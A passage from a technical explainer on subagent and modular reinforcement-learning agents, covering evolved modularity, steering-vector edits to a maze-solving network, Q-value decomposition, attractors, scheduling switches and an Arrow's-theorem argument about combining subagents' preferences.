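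This supports unplanned subagents less than it first appears to, because the evolved modules correspond to subproblems that the goals had in common. The modules handled the left and right halves of the image, and the network used both of them under both goals. A robot built on the same pattern would have one module for reading its position and another for steering. It would use both whether it was delivering or charging, and a small replaceable part would hold its current goal.

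The effect also does not appear reliably. One later attempt to repeat the image experiment, with a simpler rule for choosing parents, produced tangled networks under both constant and changing goals. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters in simulations of gene networks with alternating targets. It did not increase when only half of the target changed at a time, either.

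Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, instead attributed modularity to a penalty on connections. They used the same image task with a constant goal, and modules evolved only when connections were penalized. The modular networks also adapted faster when the goal changed once. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that the penalty also produced hierarchy, and that networks evolved without it did not become hierarchical even on tasks with a hierarchical structure.

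A third account fits switching agents better. Under modularly varying goals, the population changes its genes after every change of goal, whereas in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* a single set of genes must produce different patterns of activity in different conditions and keep its old patterns as it gains new ones. A trained robot similarly has to deliver in the morning and charge at noon with the same parameters. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* tested this kind of pressure in simulated gene networks. Selecting for a second activity pattern raised the mean of a normalised modularity score from −0.16 to 2.46, and the rise was greater in networks with fewer connections.

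### From evolution to gradient descent

A penalty on connections has similar effects in gradient descent and evolution, though the two do not have to find the same designs. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units on five calculations with a pair of numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). They silenced each weight in turn and recorded which answers became less accurate. When they kept only the weights that mattered most for one calculation, the network preserved most of its accuracy on that calculation and lost accuracy on the others. A very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, showed a similar pattern.

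The modules depended on a sparsity penalty, an extra term in the training loss that pushes unneeded weights to zero. Shi and colleagues scored how strongly the important weights' influence was concentrated on single calculations. In the deepest of the three blocks of weights, the median score after 5,000 rounds of training was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. The first block remained only weakly specialised. Penalising squared weights, which is close to the weight decay many engineers routinely use, produced larger and less specialised subnetworks than penalising absolute size. Ordinary training may therefore encourage specialisation less than the main result implies.

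The network in that experiment also never had to switch tasks, because it computed all five answers for every input and gave them in separate blocks of output. Sandbrink (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, studied a network that did have to switch. It had a layer of gates, which gradient descent adjusted together with the ordinary weights. Sandbrink made the gates change faster than the weights, kept them from going negative and limited their total activity. The gates then came to represent particular tasks without anyone assigning them, and the network switched tasks faster after longer blocks of practice and more training. Gradient descent can evidently train gates to switch tasks if a designer has included them and constrained them suitably. Most of the analysis concerns linear networks, with an extension to a nonlinear network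 that switched between two tasks.

### A maze-solver with more than one goal

The most detailed evidence from a trained agent comes from a network that nobody designed to have several goals. Langosco and colleagues trained it to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

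Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, asked whether features of the maze could predict if the network would go to the cheese or the corner. They collected about 5,000 runs in mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time, which removes a little over a third of the errors. The network was more likely to reach cheese that was closer to the decision square in a straight line, even after they allowed for the number of steps along the path. The findings were mostly the same across more than a dozen networks trained with different cheese regions.

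Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. About halfway through, it represents the maze in 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. They found 11 channels whose positive values moved with the cheese. To check that these channels affected behaviour, they replaced the 11 grids with grids from another maze. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by carrying the cheese's location, though they carry something else too.

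Setting a single number in one of the channels to 5.5 often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, even past the real cheese. The network has 32,768 numbers at that stage. The edit did not work everywhere, and it worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. In small mazes without cheese, a measure of the probability of the direct path to a target averaged 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

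They also changed the agent's behaviour with differences between activations. If A is the network's activity at that stage, the intervention is

A′ = A + α (A with cheese − A without cheese)

Subtracting the cheese vector (α = −1) made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it (α = +1) had little effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the agent there, while subtracting it had no clear effect. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both changes.

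Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals that depend on context. This is a reasonable reading of its behaviour, which emerged from training with only one reward in one kind of maze. It is less clear whether the network contains subagents. A switch based on the distance to the cheese would explain the results, but so would a single navigator that combines a pull towards the corner with a pull towards the cheese, if the second pull weakens with distance. Such a navigator would also go to nearby cheese and ignore distant cheese. The researchers located channels for the cheese, but they did not isolate a matching circuit for the corner or a part that chooses between the two.

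### Looking for goals in other agents

Other studies of trained agents have mostly found shared components. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes agents trained on grid-navigation tasks with a pressure towards few, local connections. The networks did separate into modules, but one handled horizontal movement and the other vertical movement. As with the two halves of Kashtan and Alon's image, the split followed the structure of the problem.

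In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) examined agents that learned several goals together. One agent collected objects of a given colour on a grid, and another steered a simulated underwater vehicle towards a given species. For each goal, they searched for a subset of the trained weights that would reproduce the network's Q-values, and then compared the subsets. Only about 1.5% of the weights distinguished one goal from another, and about 85% of those connected the input that identified the goal to the next layer. The rest, deeper in the network, made up roughly 0.2% of all the weights.

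This closely resembles the shared navigator with a replaceable goal. But the experimenters told the network which goal to pursue, so it is not a fair test of whether a switch would arise unprompted. The goals were also similar, since each involved finding something of the right colour. The underwater agent had learned a mediocre policy that performed about equally on every task, so there may have been little specialisation to find.

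A network can also learn to infer which goal is being pursued. The transformer in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) was trained on records of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world without subgoal labels, yet linear classifiers could read the current subgoal from its internal activity. The information was clearest deep in the network and faded close to the output as training went on. Linear classifiers can show that the information is present, but not that each subgoal has its own decision-maker or that changing this information would change the network's behaviour.

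### One agent or several?

Some researchers doubt that trained networks store goals in any identifiable form. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable in the weights. In its experiment with up to 1,000 small linear networks, each trained on one of two tasks, neither linear nor non-linear classifiers could identify a network's task from its weights.

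That result is hard to extend to the maze-solver. The "goals" were simple classification tasks, and the classifiers took raw weights as input, whereas Mini and colleagues looked at the network's activity while it was running. Two networks can compute the same thing with quite different weights, because renumbering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its behaviour. The experiment is a good reason not to expect a goal to have one recognisable signature across many networks, but it leaves open whether a particular network has a part that tracks a particular goal.

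Redundancy also makes the search harder. *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026) describes removing a component that earlier analysis had identified as critical for capitalising words. Behaviour barely changed because other parts of the network compensated. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a structure is absent. The maze-solver's 11 overlapping channels, and the further ones that nobody located, pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Kerce changes the architecture and the training signal to make modules visible, which implies that they are not readily visible in standard transformers.

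A commenter on Kidd's post raised a deeper doubt, about the word "subagent". The commenter argued that people have preferences about thoughts, because a complete future state of the world is too complicated to have a preference about. Each thought is about one aspect of the future, so the same future can be attractive when someone attends to one aspect and unpleasant when they attend to another. An observer who treats each of those preferences as a little person will describe conflicting subagents, although only one process was doing the thinking. The commenter considered this description reasonable, provided that the process really does plan backwards from whichever preference is active.

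The boundaries between subagents can be drawn almost anywhere. One could call each layer of a three-layer network an agent that sends messages to the next, without changing anything about the network's training or behaviour. The term is informative only if the proposed subagents do something that a single planner with a changing goal would not. For example, two planners could prepare rival plans at the same time, as in the fight-or-flee case, while a single planner would have to prepare them one after the other. Separate planners could also fail independently of each other.

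If the warehouse robot had developed two complete subagents, removing the charging one would leave delivery intact. If it had one navigator and two stored destinations, damage to the navigator would impair both delivery and charging, and an engineer who wanted to stop the charging would have to edit a destination instead. The single-number edits in the maze fit the second possibility at least as well as the first. Proposals to find a subagent's goal and freeze it assume that distinct subagents exist, and so does the question of whether a committee of subagents has one goal. Kidd considers it unsettled whether subagents are a useful way to divide up the human brain, let alone a trained network.

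## Why can subagents that are each right about their own goal fail together?

Subagents that each pursue the right goal can fail together because each one's plan may depend on controlling the agent when it won't be in control. Russell and Zimdars's Q-decomposition, which sums the subagents' value estimates to choose actions, guarantees the best overall policy if the subagents learn by Sarsa but not if they learn by Q-learning.

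Q-values give the combiner more information than recommendations would. Suppose the warehouse robot's charging subagent assigns Q-values of 10, 9 and 0 to left, wait and right, and its delivery subagent assigns them 0, 9 and 10. If each subagent could only recommend an action, the combiner would have to choose between left and right. The Q-values show that waiting is nearly as good as each subagent's first choice, with a total of 18 compared with 10 for left or right.

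That compromise is only as good as the numbers behind it, which depend on the learning rule. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, subagent j receives reward rⱼ, and the agent arrives in state s′, where it takes action a′. The subagent then moves its estimate of Qⱼ(s, a) towards a target:

Sarsa: rⱼ + γ Qⱼ(s′, a′)

Q-learning: rⱼ + γ max_b Qⱼ(s′, b)

Only the Q-learning target relies on the next action that subagent j values most, which the combiner may never take. This is harmless for a learner with full control, because it can always take its best action, but a subagent that shares control often can't.

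### Adding up futures that exclude one another

Summing is exact if every subagent values the same policy. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the reason, which is that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. If the agent's reward is a weighted sum of its subagents' rewards, with weights wⱼ, then for any policy π

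Q_π(s, a) = Σⱼ wⱼ Qⱼ,π(s, a)

Under egocentric planning, each subagent values a different policy, the one it would follow if it had sole control. Laroche and colleagues derive the resulting error from the equation that each egocentric subagent's Q-values satisfy once it has finished learning:

Qⱼ(s, a) = E[ rⱼ + γ max_b Qⱼ(s′, b) ]

Adding these up, with r for the agent's total reward and Q_Σ for the combined Q-value, gives

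Q_Σ(s, a) = E[ r + γ Σⱼ wⱼ max_b Qⱼ(s′, b) ]

The whole agent's true optimal values, Q*, satisfy a different equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max_b Q*(s′, b) ]

In the true equation, the agent picks one next action for all its goals, while in the egocentric one each subagent picks its own. Suppose that in the next state the delivery subagent values left at 2 and right at 10, while the charging subagent values left at 6 and right at 1. The separate maxima add up to 16, but the robot can only go one way, and the better direction, right, totals 11.

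Egocentric planning can overestimate what the agent will achieve but can't underestimate it, because a sum of separate maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum. For tasks without negative rewards, Singh and Cohn had earlier proved in *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes* that the true value lies between the largest of the subagents' best values and the sum of them all. It equals the sum if the goals never compete for an action. It can't be lower than the largest single value, because the agent can always serve that one subagent and ignore the others.

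The overestimate appears only in the term multiplied by γ, so it disappears when γ is 0 and only immediate rewards count. In that case, *Lever* (2026), a method for reusing stored policies, adds stored Q-values directly. At higher values of γ, the overestimate can change the agent's behaviour because it tends to favour actions that keep several incompatible plans open, and standing still can keep them all open. If it added the same amount to every action's value, the ranking of actions would stay the same and the agent would behave as before.

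### Attractors

Laroche and colleagues give an example with three fruits on a grid. One fruit is two steps away from the agent to the north, one to the east and one to the west, and there is a wall to the south. Each fruit is worth 1 and has its own subagent. If the agent walks into the wall, it stays where it is, and each subagent then expects to collect its fruit after two more steps. A reward on the third step is worth γ² now, so staying scores 3γ² summed over the three subagents.

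If the agent moves north instead, the northern fruit's subagent expects its reward on the second step, which is worth γ. The agent is now three steps from each of the other fruits, so their subagents expect a reward on the fourth step, worth γ³ each. Moving therefore scores γ + 2γ³, and by symmetry east and west score the same. The difference between staying and moving is

3γ² − (γ + 2γ³) = γ(2γ − 1)(1 − γ)

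which is positive whenever γ lies between 0.5 and 1.

| Discount factor | Staying, 3γ² | Moving, γ + 2γ³ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.43 | 2.36 | Stay |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.53 | Move |

At γ = 0.9 the agent walks into the wall, stays where it is, and gets the same scores on the next step, so it repeats the move forever. Each subagent is right about its own fruit, because it could collect that fruit in two steps if it had control. But the agent can't collect all three fruits at once. They are four steps apart, so the best possible plan collects them on steps 2, 6 and 10, which is worth γ + γ⁵ + γ⁹, or 1.88, less than the 2.43 the agent assigns to staying.

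An attractor is a state s in which

maxₐ Σⱼ wⱼ Qⱼ(s, a) < γ Σⱼ wⱼ maxₐ Qⱼ(s, a)

where the left side leaves out the action of staying put, if there is one. The left side is the best total that the agent can get by doing something else. The right side is the total for losing a step and then giving every subagent its favourite action. Laroche and colleagues prove that a state is an attractor exactly when an egocentric agent would stay there if it could. An agent that can't stand still may be trapped too, if it wanders among a group of such states without ever reaching a goal.

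The problem has been compared to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies between food and water because it cannot choose. The donkey's options are equally good, so tossing a coin would save it. At an attractor, however, staying has the highest score, so there is no tie to break.

Two goals are enough to cause this failure if reaching one rules out the other. Suppose the warehouse robot is one step from both the hatch, worth 10, and the dock, worth 6, and its shift ends when it reaches either. At γ = 0.9, waiting scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 14.4, while delivering to the hatch scores 10. The robot would wait for any γ above 10/16, or 0.625.

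Some worlds rule out attractors. If every move can be undone, no reward is negative and moves have no random effects, then a state with |A| available actions cannot be an attractor as long as

γ ≤ 1 / (|A| − 1)

With four directions, the limit on γ is one third. In a corridor with only left and right, the limit is 1, so attractors cannot occur. Guaranteeing no attractors in an open grid means heavily discounting later rewards. With γ at one third, a reward on the fifth step is worth about 1% of its full value.

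Attractors are also impossible if every subagent is "progressive", meaning that no action is worse for it than losing a turn. This condition can hold when jobs compete for a machine and each job either advances or waits. It fails in navigation, where walking towards one goal usually means walking away from another.

### The Pac-Boy experiment

Laroche and colleagues tested egocentric planning in Pac-Boy, a small game modelled on Pac-Man. The player moves north, south, east or west through an 11 × 11 maze with 76 open positions. At the start of each game, every position except the player's has a 50% chance of holding a fruit. Eating a fruit gives a reward of +1, and touching either of two randomly moving ghosts gives −10. The game ends when the player has eaten all the fruit or after 300 steps.

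The full game has about 10²⁸ states, too many to list in a table. Each possible fruit position had its own subagent, whose only inputs were the player's position and whether that fruit was still there. Each ghost also had a subagent, whose inputs were the player's position and that ghost's position, giving it 5,776 states. A combiner added up the subagents' Q-values. Training ran for 50 rounds of 20,000 steps, with 80 test games after each round. Eating every fruit without touching a ghost would score 37.5 on average, while random play scores about −80.

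Four versions of this agent were compared with two single learners. Agnostic and empathic planning are alternatives to egocentric planning, and each values different future actions.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| One Q-learner with a linear model | Slightly worse than egocentric planning at γ = 0.9 |
| One deep Q-network | Far from the best possible score, with occasional ghost collisions |
| Egocentric subagents, γ = 0.9 | Stuck at an attractor |
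| Egocentric subagents, γ = 0.4 | Near-optimal |
| Agnostic subagents, γ = 0.9 | Better than the deep Q-network, but rarely ate all the fruit |
| Empathic subagents, γ = 0.9 | Near-optimal, though it struggled with the last fruits |

With egocentric planning at γ = 0.9, the player went straight to the middle of the maze and stood there. When a ghost came too close, the player avoided it perfectly. Nearly all the agent's subagents, about 37 at the start of a typical game, had the goal of getting fruit, but someone watching might conclude that the agent had learned to value safety or the centre of the maze.

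Lowering γ to 0.4 removed the problem. This is above the guaranteed limit of one third. But the player can stand still only by walking into a wall, which leaves at most three directions that lead to fruit, so Laroche and colleagues relax the limit to one half. The lower value also suited this game because heading for the nearest fruit is close to the best strategy. The egocentric agent at 0.4 trained slightly faster than the empathic one and tended to finish about 20 steps sooner.

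Lowering γ removes attractors by making the agent short-sighted, but it also makes distant goals hard to detect when rewards are noisy. A fruit ten steps away is worth 0.39 at a γ of 0.9 and less than 0.0003 at a γ of 0.4. When the researchers added random noise to every subagent's reward on each step, the empathic agent outperformed the egocentric one, even with noise of 100 times the variance.

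Pac-Boy shows that attractors occur in practice, but one small game can't show how often. A separate experiment by the same researchers suggests why designers use egocentric planning anyway. They trained neural networks on 1,000 examples to predict the value of states in a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits. The true optimal values would have produced better play if learned perfectly, but the egocentric values were easier to learn and produced better play in practice. That advantage tended to shrink sharply as γ approached 1 and attractors appeared.

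### Valuing a future the agent can have

Subagents' Q-values add up correctly if all of them value the same sequence of later actions. Agnostic planning achieves this by having each subagent assume that the agent will act completely at random after the current step:

Qⱼ(s, a) = E[ rⱼ + (γ/|A|) Σ_b Qⱼ(s′, b) ]

This equation averages over actions where the egocentric one takes the maximum. Adding the subagents' averages gives the same result as averaging their sum, so the combined value is what the whole agent would get by acting at random from the next step onward. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) prove this equality, which rules out attractors, in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*.

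The values can still point towards a fruit even though the agent will not act at random, because a random walker that starts near a fruit tends to find it sooner than one that starts far away. Van Seijen and colleagues tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid with five fruits placed among ten possible positions. Their summing agent did better with agnostic values than with egocentric ones, and better than a standard deep Q-network of the same size. They also report above-human scores on the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*.

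Agnostic planning makes a subagent too cautious near danger. Suppose the agent has to cross a bridge in three steps, and at each step one of the four possible actions sends it over the edge. An agent that simply walked forward would be safe, but one that acted at random would survive only 0.75³, or 42%, of the time. An agnostic subagent plans as if the agent will act at random, so if it penalises falling, it will keep the agent off the bridge. Laroche and colleagues observed the same tendency in Pac-Boy, where the agnostic agent was inefficient at collecting fruit near ghosts.

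Empathic planning, which they introduced, has each subagent value the actions that the combiner will choose. If f(s′) is the action with the largest total in state s′, each subagent's values satisfy

Qⱼ(s, a) = E[ rⱼ + γ Qⱼ(s′, f(s′)) ]

The proof that this leads to the best overall policy takes three steps. Adding the equations for all the subagents gives

Q_Σ(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q_Σ(s′, f(s′)) ]

Since f(s′) is the action that maximises the total, this is the same as

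Q_Σ(s, a) = E[ r + γ max_b Q_Σ(s′, b) ]

This is the equation for the whole agent's optimal Q-values, and it has only one solution, so the summed values must be the optimal ones. In the three-fruit example with γ = 0.9, moving would be worth 1.88, the value of the best real plan. Staying would be worth 0.9 × 1.88 = 1.69, so the agent would move.

Empathic planning is close to the Sarsa version of Q-decomposition, except that Sarsa also learns from the random actions an agent takes to explore. Deep-learning systems have used the same idea. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) gives the update rules of two architectures that learn a separate value for each source of reward. The earlier one, from van Seijen and colleagues, updates each value using the next action that is best for that value, while RD² (2020) uses the action that maximises the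 sum of the values.

Learning many values at once can still introduce errors. MacGlashan and colleagues adapted soft actor-critic, a standard method for continuous control, to learn a separate value for each part of the reward under the agent's actual policy. The standard method trains two networks to estimate value and uses the lower estimate, because learned estimates tend to be too high. Their first version took the lower estimate separately for each part of the reward. If one network estimates two parts at 5 and 1, and the other estimates them at 2 and 4, both totals are 6, but the lower estimates add up to only 3.

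That version did significantly worse than the standard method across eight simulated control tasks. The researchers then took all the estimates from whichever network had the lower total, and adjusted training so that the parts' updates interfered less with each other. With both changes, the method slightly outperformed the standard one overall, though its scores varied more. So using separate values under a shared policy doesn't necessarily make an agent worse, but the order in which the agent adds and compares them matters.

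### Why each subagent needs to see everything

The proof for empathic planning requires every subagent to know f(s′), the action the combiner would take next. That action depends on all the goals, so a subagent can predict it reliably only if it sees everything that affects any of them. In Pac-Boy, a fruit's subagent sees the player's position but not the other fruits or the ghosts. From the same square, the player might turn east in one game and west in another, and the subagent couldn't tell the two situations apart.

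The warehouse robot could have the same problem. Suppose its delivery subagent doesn't receive the battery level. If the battery is charged, the robot will reach the hatch on the third step, and the delivery is worth 8.1. If the battery is low, the combiner will turn the robot round, and the attempt is worth nothing. If the battery is low one time in five, the subagent learns a value of 0.8 × 8.1 = 6.48 for both situations, which is too low when the battery is charged and too high when it is low.

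Laroche and colleagues let each subagent replace f(s′) with an estimate based on what it can see. If these estimates differ, the combiner is again adding values for different futures. The optimality proof no longer applies, and learning is no longer guaranteed to converge. It always converged in their experiments, and the empathic Pac-Boy agent was near-optimal after 10 rounds of training, even though its subagents saw only part of the game.

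Showing every subagent the full state restores the guarantee but removes the main reason for splitting the task, which is to give each subagent a smaller problem. The rabbit's two subagents would each face 15,625 states instead of 625. If the subagents use tables and learn at the same rate, the sum of their empathic updates equals the update of one Q-learner trained on the total reward. The agent is then a single learner that stores separate values for each goal, which may help an engineer see which goal is behind a decision.

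*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a related setting, where the learner adds up Q-values for groups of agents. It bounds the error of the learned total by three terms. The first is for imperfect learning, the second for the gap between independently learned values and the best sum when actions are chosen jointly, and the third for whatever a sum of limited parts cannot represent. More training data shrinks only the first. Subagents can therefore know their own tasks perfectly and still leave the agent with a large error.

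### Repairing subagents that trained alone

Engineers may already have good subagents and not want to retrain them. Singh and Cohn propose using the subagents' values as limits on the true value. For each state the agent might reach, their algorithm starts with the sum of the subagents' values as the upper limit and the largest of those values as the lower limit. It then narrows the limits by repeatedly updating them, looking one step ahead each time. If the upper limit for one action falls below the lower limit for another, the algorithm permanently discards the worse action.

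In a test on a grid, an agent looked for food and avoided a predator. Choosing actions directly from the subagents' values performed well below the optimum. The merging algorithm reached the optimum with a fourth to a fifth of the updates needed to solve the combined task from scratch. The algorithm needs a model of how the world responds to actions, and it still has to work through the combined states, though with less computation.

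Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, learn a correction instead. They keep the subagents fixed and train a neural network, δ, that sees the whole state and supplies what the sum is missing:

Q*(s, a) ≈ Σⱼ Qⱼ(sⱼ, a) + δ(s, a)

One test was a simulated fishery based on an example from Russell and Zimdars. Ten boats fish in separate regions, and each season a commissioner lets each boat catch 10%, 30%, 50% or all of the fish in its region. The remaining fish breed as one population and spread out across the regions again. A value learned for a single boat treats the future stock as depending only on that boat's catch, but the stock depends on the catches of all ten.

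Summing these solo values scored an average of 12.62 over 100 simulations, hardly better than the 12.47 from a fixed rule of catching 30% every season. Ten networks that learned together, with access to the whole state and the total reward, scored 13.7. The solo values with a learned correction scored 13.9, using the same total training experience. The loss from summing was modest here, and the summing commissioner did not exhaust the stock, unlike fixed rules that allowed catching half or all of the fish.

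A second test simulated a car approaching a crosswalk with up to ten pedestrians, some hidden behind an obstacle. Bouton and colleagues trained a subagent to avoid one pedestrian and applied it to each pedestrian separately. They combined the resulting values by either adding them or using only the lowest, which belongs to the pedestrian most at risk. The table gives the fastest average crossing time among policies that had no collisions in 1,000 simulations.

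| Method | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of values | 10.06 s | 9.84 s |
| Lowest value | 9.65 s | 8.38 s |
| One network trained on the full problem | 10.70 s | – |

The first two rows use the same subagents, so the difference between the sum and the lowest value comes from the combiner. The correction helped in both cases, but the researchers don't guarantee that its training will converge or avoid a poor solution. The correction also needs information about all the pedestrians at once, which the separate subagents did not need.

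### Switching at the wrong time

A switch can fail even though it never adds up Q-values. In an invented example, an agent starts at position 4 in a corridor numbered 0 to 8, with water at 0 and food at 8. One subagent always takes the shortest route to water, the other always takes the shortest route to food, and each waits when it arrives. The switch alternates between them at fixed intervals, starting with the water subagent.

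If the switch changes every four steps, the agent walks from position 4 to position 0 and reaches the water. The food subagent then takes it back to position 4, where the water subagent regains control. The agent repeats this forever and never reaches the food. If the switch changes every eight steps, the agent reaches the water on step 4, waits there until step 8, and reaches the food on step 16.

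| Steps per turn | Where the agent ends up walking | Reaches water | Reaches food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Between 1 and 4 | No | No |
| 4 | Between 0 and 4 | Yes | No |
| 6 | Between 0 and 6 | Yes | No |
| 8 | Between 0 and 8 | Yes | Yes |

A summing agent would have no trouble in the corridor, which can't contain an attractor. If the two goals were equally valuable and each counted once, it would break the tie at the start, walk to one goal and then cross to the other, finishing in 12 steps. On the three-fruit grid, however, the summing agent stands still at γ = 0.9, while a switch that gave any one subagent two steps in a row would collect a fruit.

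The remedies differ too. At position 0, a food subagent trained alone expects to eat on the eighth step, which is worth 0.48 at γ = 0.9. Under the four-step timetable, the true value is 0. Further training by Sarsa would correct the estimate, but it would not help the agent eat, since the agent cannot cover eight positions in four steps. It could even do damage, because with every action correctly valued at 0, the subagent would have no reason to walk towards the food if an engineer later lengthened its turns.

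An engineer has to change the switch instead. Letting each subagent keep control until it reaches its goal would solve the corridor problem, but a subagent whose goal had become unreachable would never give up control. It would also be a poor rule for the rabbit, which can't wait until it has found food to react to the wolf. Choosing how long each turn lasts is therefore a scheduling problem, which gets harder if hunger and thirst grow while the agent is doing something else.

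A switch could also choose between subagents by comparing their values. For some neural-network policies, *Lever* gives control to whichever stored policy assigns the current state the highest value. In the corridor, this rule would commit the agent to one goal after its first step, because each step towards that goal raises its subagent's value and lowers the other's. But the values are comparable only if the subagents measure reward on the same scale, which a fixed timetable does not require.

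## How can the switch weigh one goal against another?

A switch or combiner can weigh one goal against another only if the goals are on a common scale, and the subagents' Q-values alone don't provide one. Suppose subagent A values left at 1.0 and right at 0.2, while subagent B values left at 0.1 and right at 0.8. The sums are 1.1 for left and 1.0 for right, so an agent that adds the values goes left. Multiplying all of B's rewards by ten would change its values to 1 and 8 and the sums to 2.0 and 8.2, so the agent would go right, even though B still ranks the two actions the same way.

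In this state, the agent's choice changes once the multiplier exceeds 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. Other states tolerate a larger multiplier. Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, works through a case in which the wolf stands between the rabbit and its food, which is to the right. The food subagent values right at 0.8 and left at 0.62 (the dissertation misprints this as 0.72), and the wolf-avoiding subagent values right at −0.4 and left at 0.95. The totals are 1.57 for left and 0.4 for right, so the rabbit goes left. With food rewards ten times larger, the totals are 7.15 for left and 7.6 for right, and the rabbit walks into the wolf. Here the multiplier has to exceed 7.5 to change the choice, so an agent with moderately mismatched rewards could pass a test in this position and still choose wrongly where the totals are closer.

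Reward scales are likely to differ when different people write the subagents. Simpkins and Isbell point out that each earlier modular agent had been the work of a single team, which had given its subagents comparable rewards. Subagents with identical rewards can still have values on different scales if their discount factors (γ) differ. A reward of 1 on every step has a total discounted value of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 2 at γ = 0.5, so a far-sighted subagent can outweigh a short-sighted one.

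Some switches have the same problem as sums. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) describes two that use the subagents' Q-values. Top-Q gives control to the subagent with the highest single value, and W-learning gives it to the subagent that would lose most by not getting its preferred action. The table shows both applied to A and B, along with two ways of combining the values.

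| Rule | Original values | B's values × 10 | B's values + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the values | Left | Right | Left |
| Top-Q | Left | Right | Right |
| W-learning | Left | Right | Left |
| Multiply the values | Right | Right | Left |

The last column matters because adding a constant to all of a subagent's Q-values doesn't change its behaviour either. In a task that never ends, for example, an extra reward of 0.1 on every step raises them all by 1 at γ = 0.9. Multiplying the subagents' values prevents changes of scale from affecting the agent's choices but allows these shifts to affect them.

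### Arrow's theorem inside one agent

The impossibility proof that Simpkins and Isbell summarise comes from Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*. To apply Arrow's theorem, they treated the agent as a small society in which the subagents are voters and the actions are candidates. One would like the rule that combines the subagents' preferences to meet five conditions:

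- Universality: the rule works for any set of subagents.
- Unanimity: if every subagent prefers an action, the agent takes it.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the comparison between two actions does not depend on whether a third is available.
- Scale invariance: rescaling one subagent's Q-values does not change the agent's choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no subagent gets its way all the time.

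With three or more actions, no rule meets all five.

The first step of the argument is that the switch can't use the sizes of the Q-values. By independence, it can compare left with right using only the subagents' values for those two actions. By scale invariance, it can't use the gap between those values either, because stretching and shifting can turn B's 0.1 and 0.8 into any other two numbers in the same order, such as 0 and 1,000. The switch can therefore use only the fact that B prefers right. This step depends on allowing shifts as well as stretches, because if Q-values were always positive and designers could only stretch them, multiplying the values together would satisfy all the conditions. Q-values can be negative, however, as with the wolf-avoider's −0.4.

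The rule therefore has only rankings to work with. Suppose the warehouse robot has a third subagent, which keeps the aisle clear, and the three subagents rank the actions like this:

| Subagent | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | Left | Wait | Right |
| Delivery | Right | Left | Wait |
| Aisle | Wait | Right | Left |

If two of three subagents prefer going left to waiting, two prefer waiting to going right, and two prefer going right to going left, the majority preferences form a cycle, and voting gives no best action.

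The same three rankings show why other rules fail too. A group of subagents is decisive if the rule follows the group whenever its members agree, whatever the other subagents prefer. Unanimity makes the full set of subagents decisive. If charging and delivery are decisive together, the rule must rank left above wait, because both prefer left. If the rule also ranks left above right, it follows charging against the other two subagents. If it doesn't, right is at least as high as left and therefore above wait, so the rule follows delivery against the other two. Either way, one subagent has overruled the rest on one pair of actions, and a further step in Arrow's proof shows that a subagent with this power over one pair has it over every pair. Repeating the argument reduces any decisive group, however large, to a single dictator.

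The proof assumes that the rule ranks actions consistently. For example, if right ties with left and left beats wait, then right must beat wait. With only two actions, the ranking can't be circular, and majority voting meets the conditions except when there is a tie.

An obvious repair is to normalise the Q-values by rescaling each subagent's values so that its worst available action scores 0 and its best scores 1. For A and B, left and right then tie with a total of 1 each. Suppose the agent can also wait, which A values at 0.2 and B at −1.3. B's range grows from 0.7 to 2.1, its score for left rises from 0 to 0.67, and left beats right by 1.67 to 1. Normalising stops changes of scale from affecting the agent's choice, but it violates independence, because an action the agent was never going to take has broken the tie between the other two.

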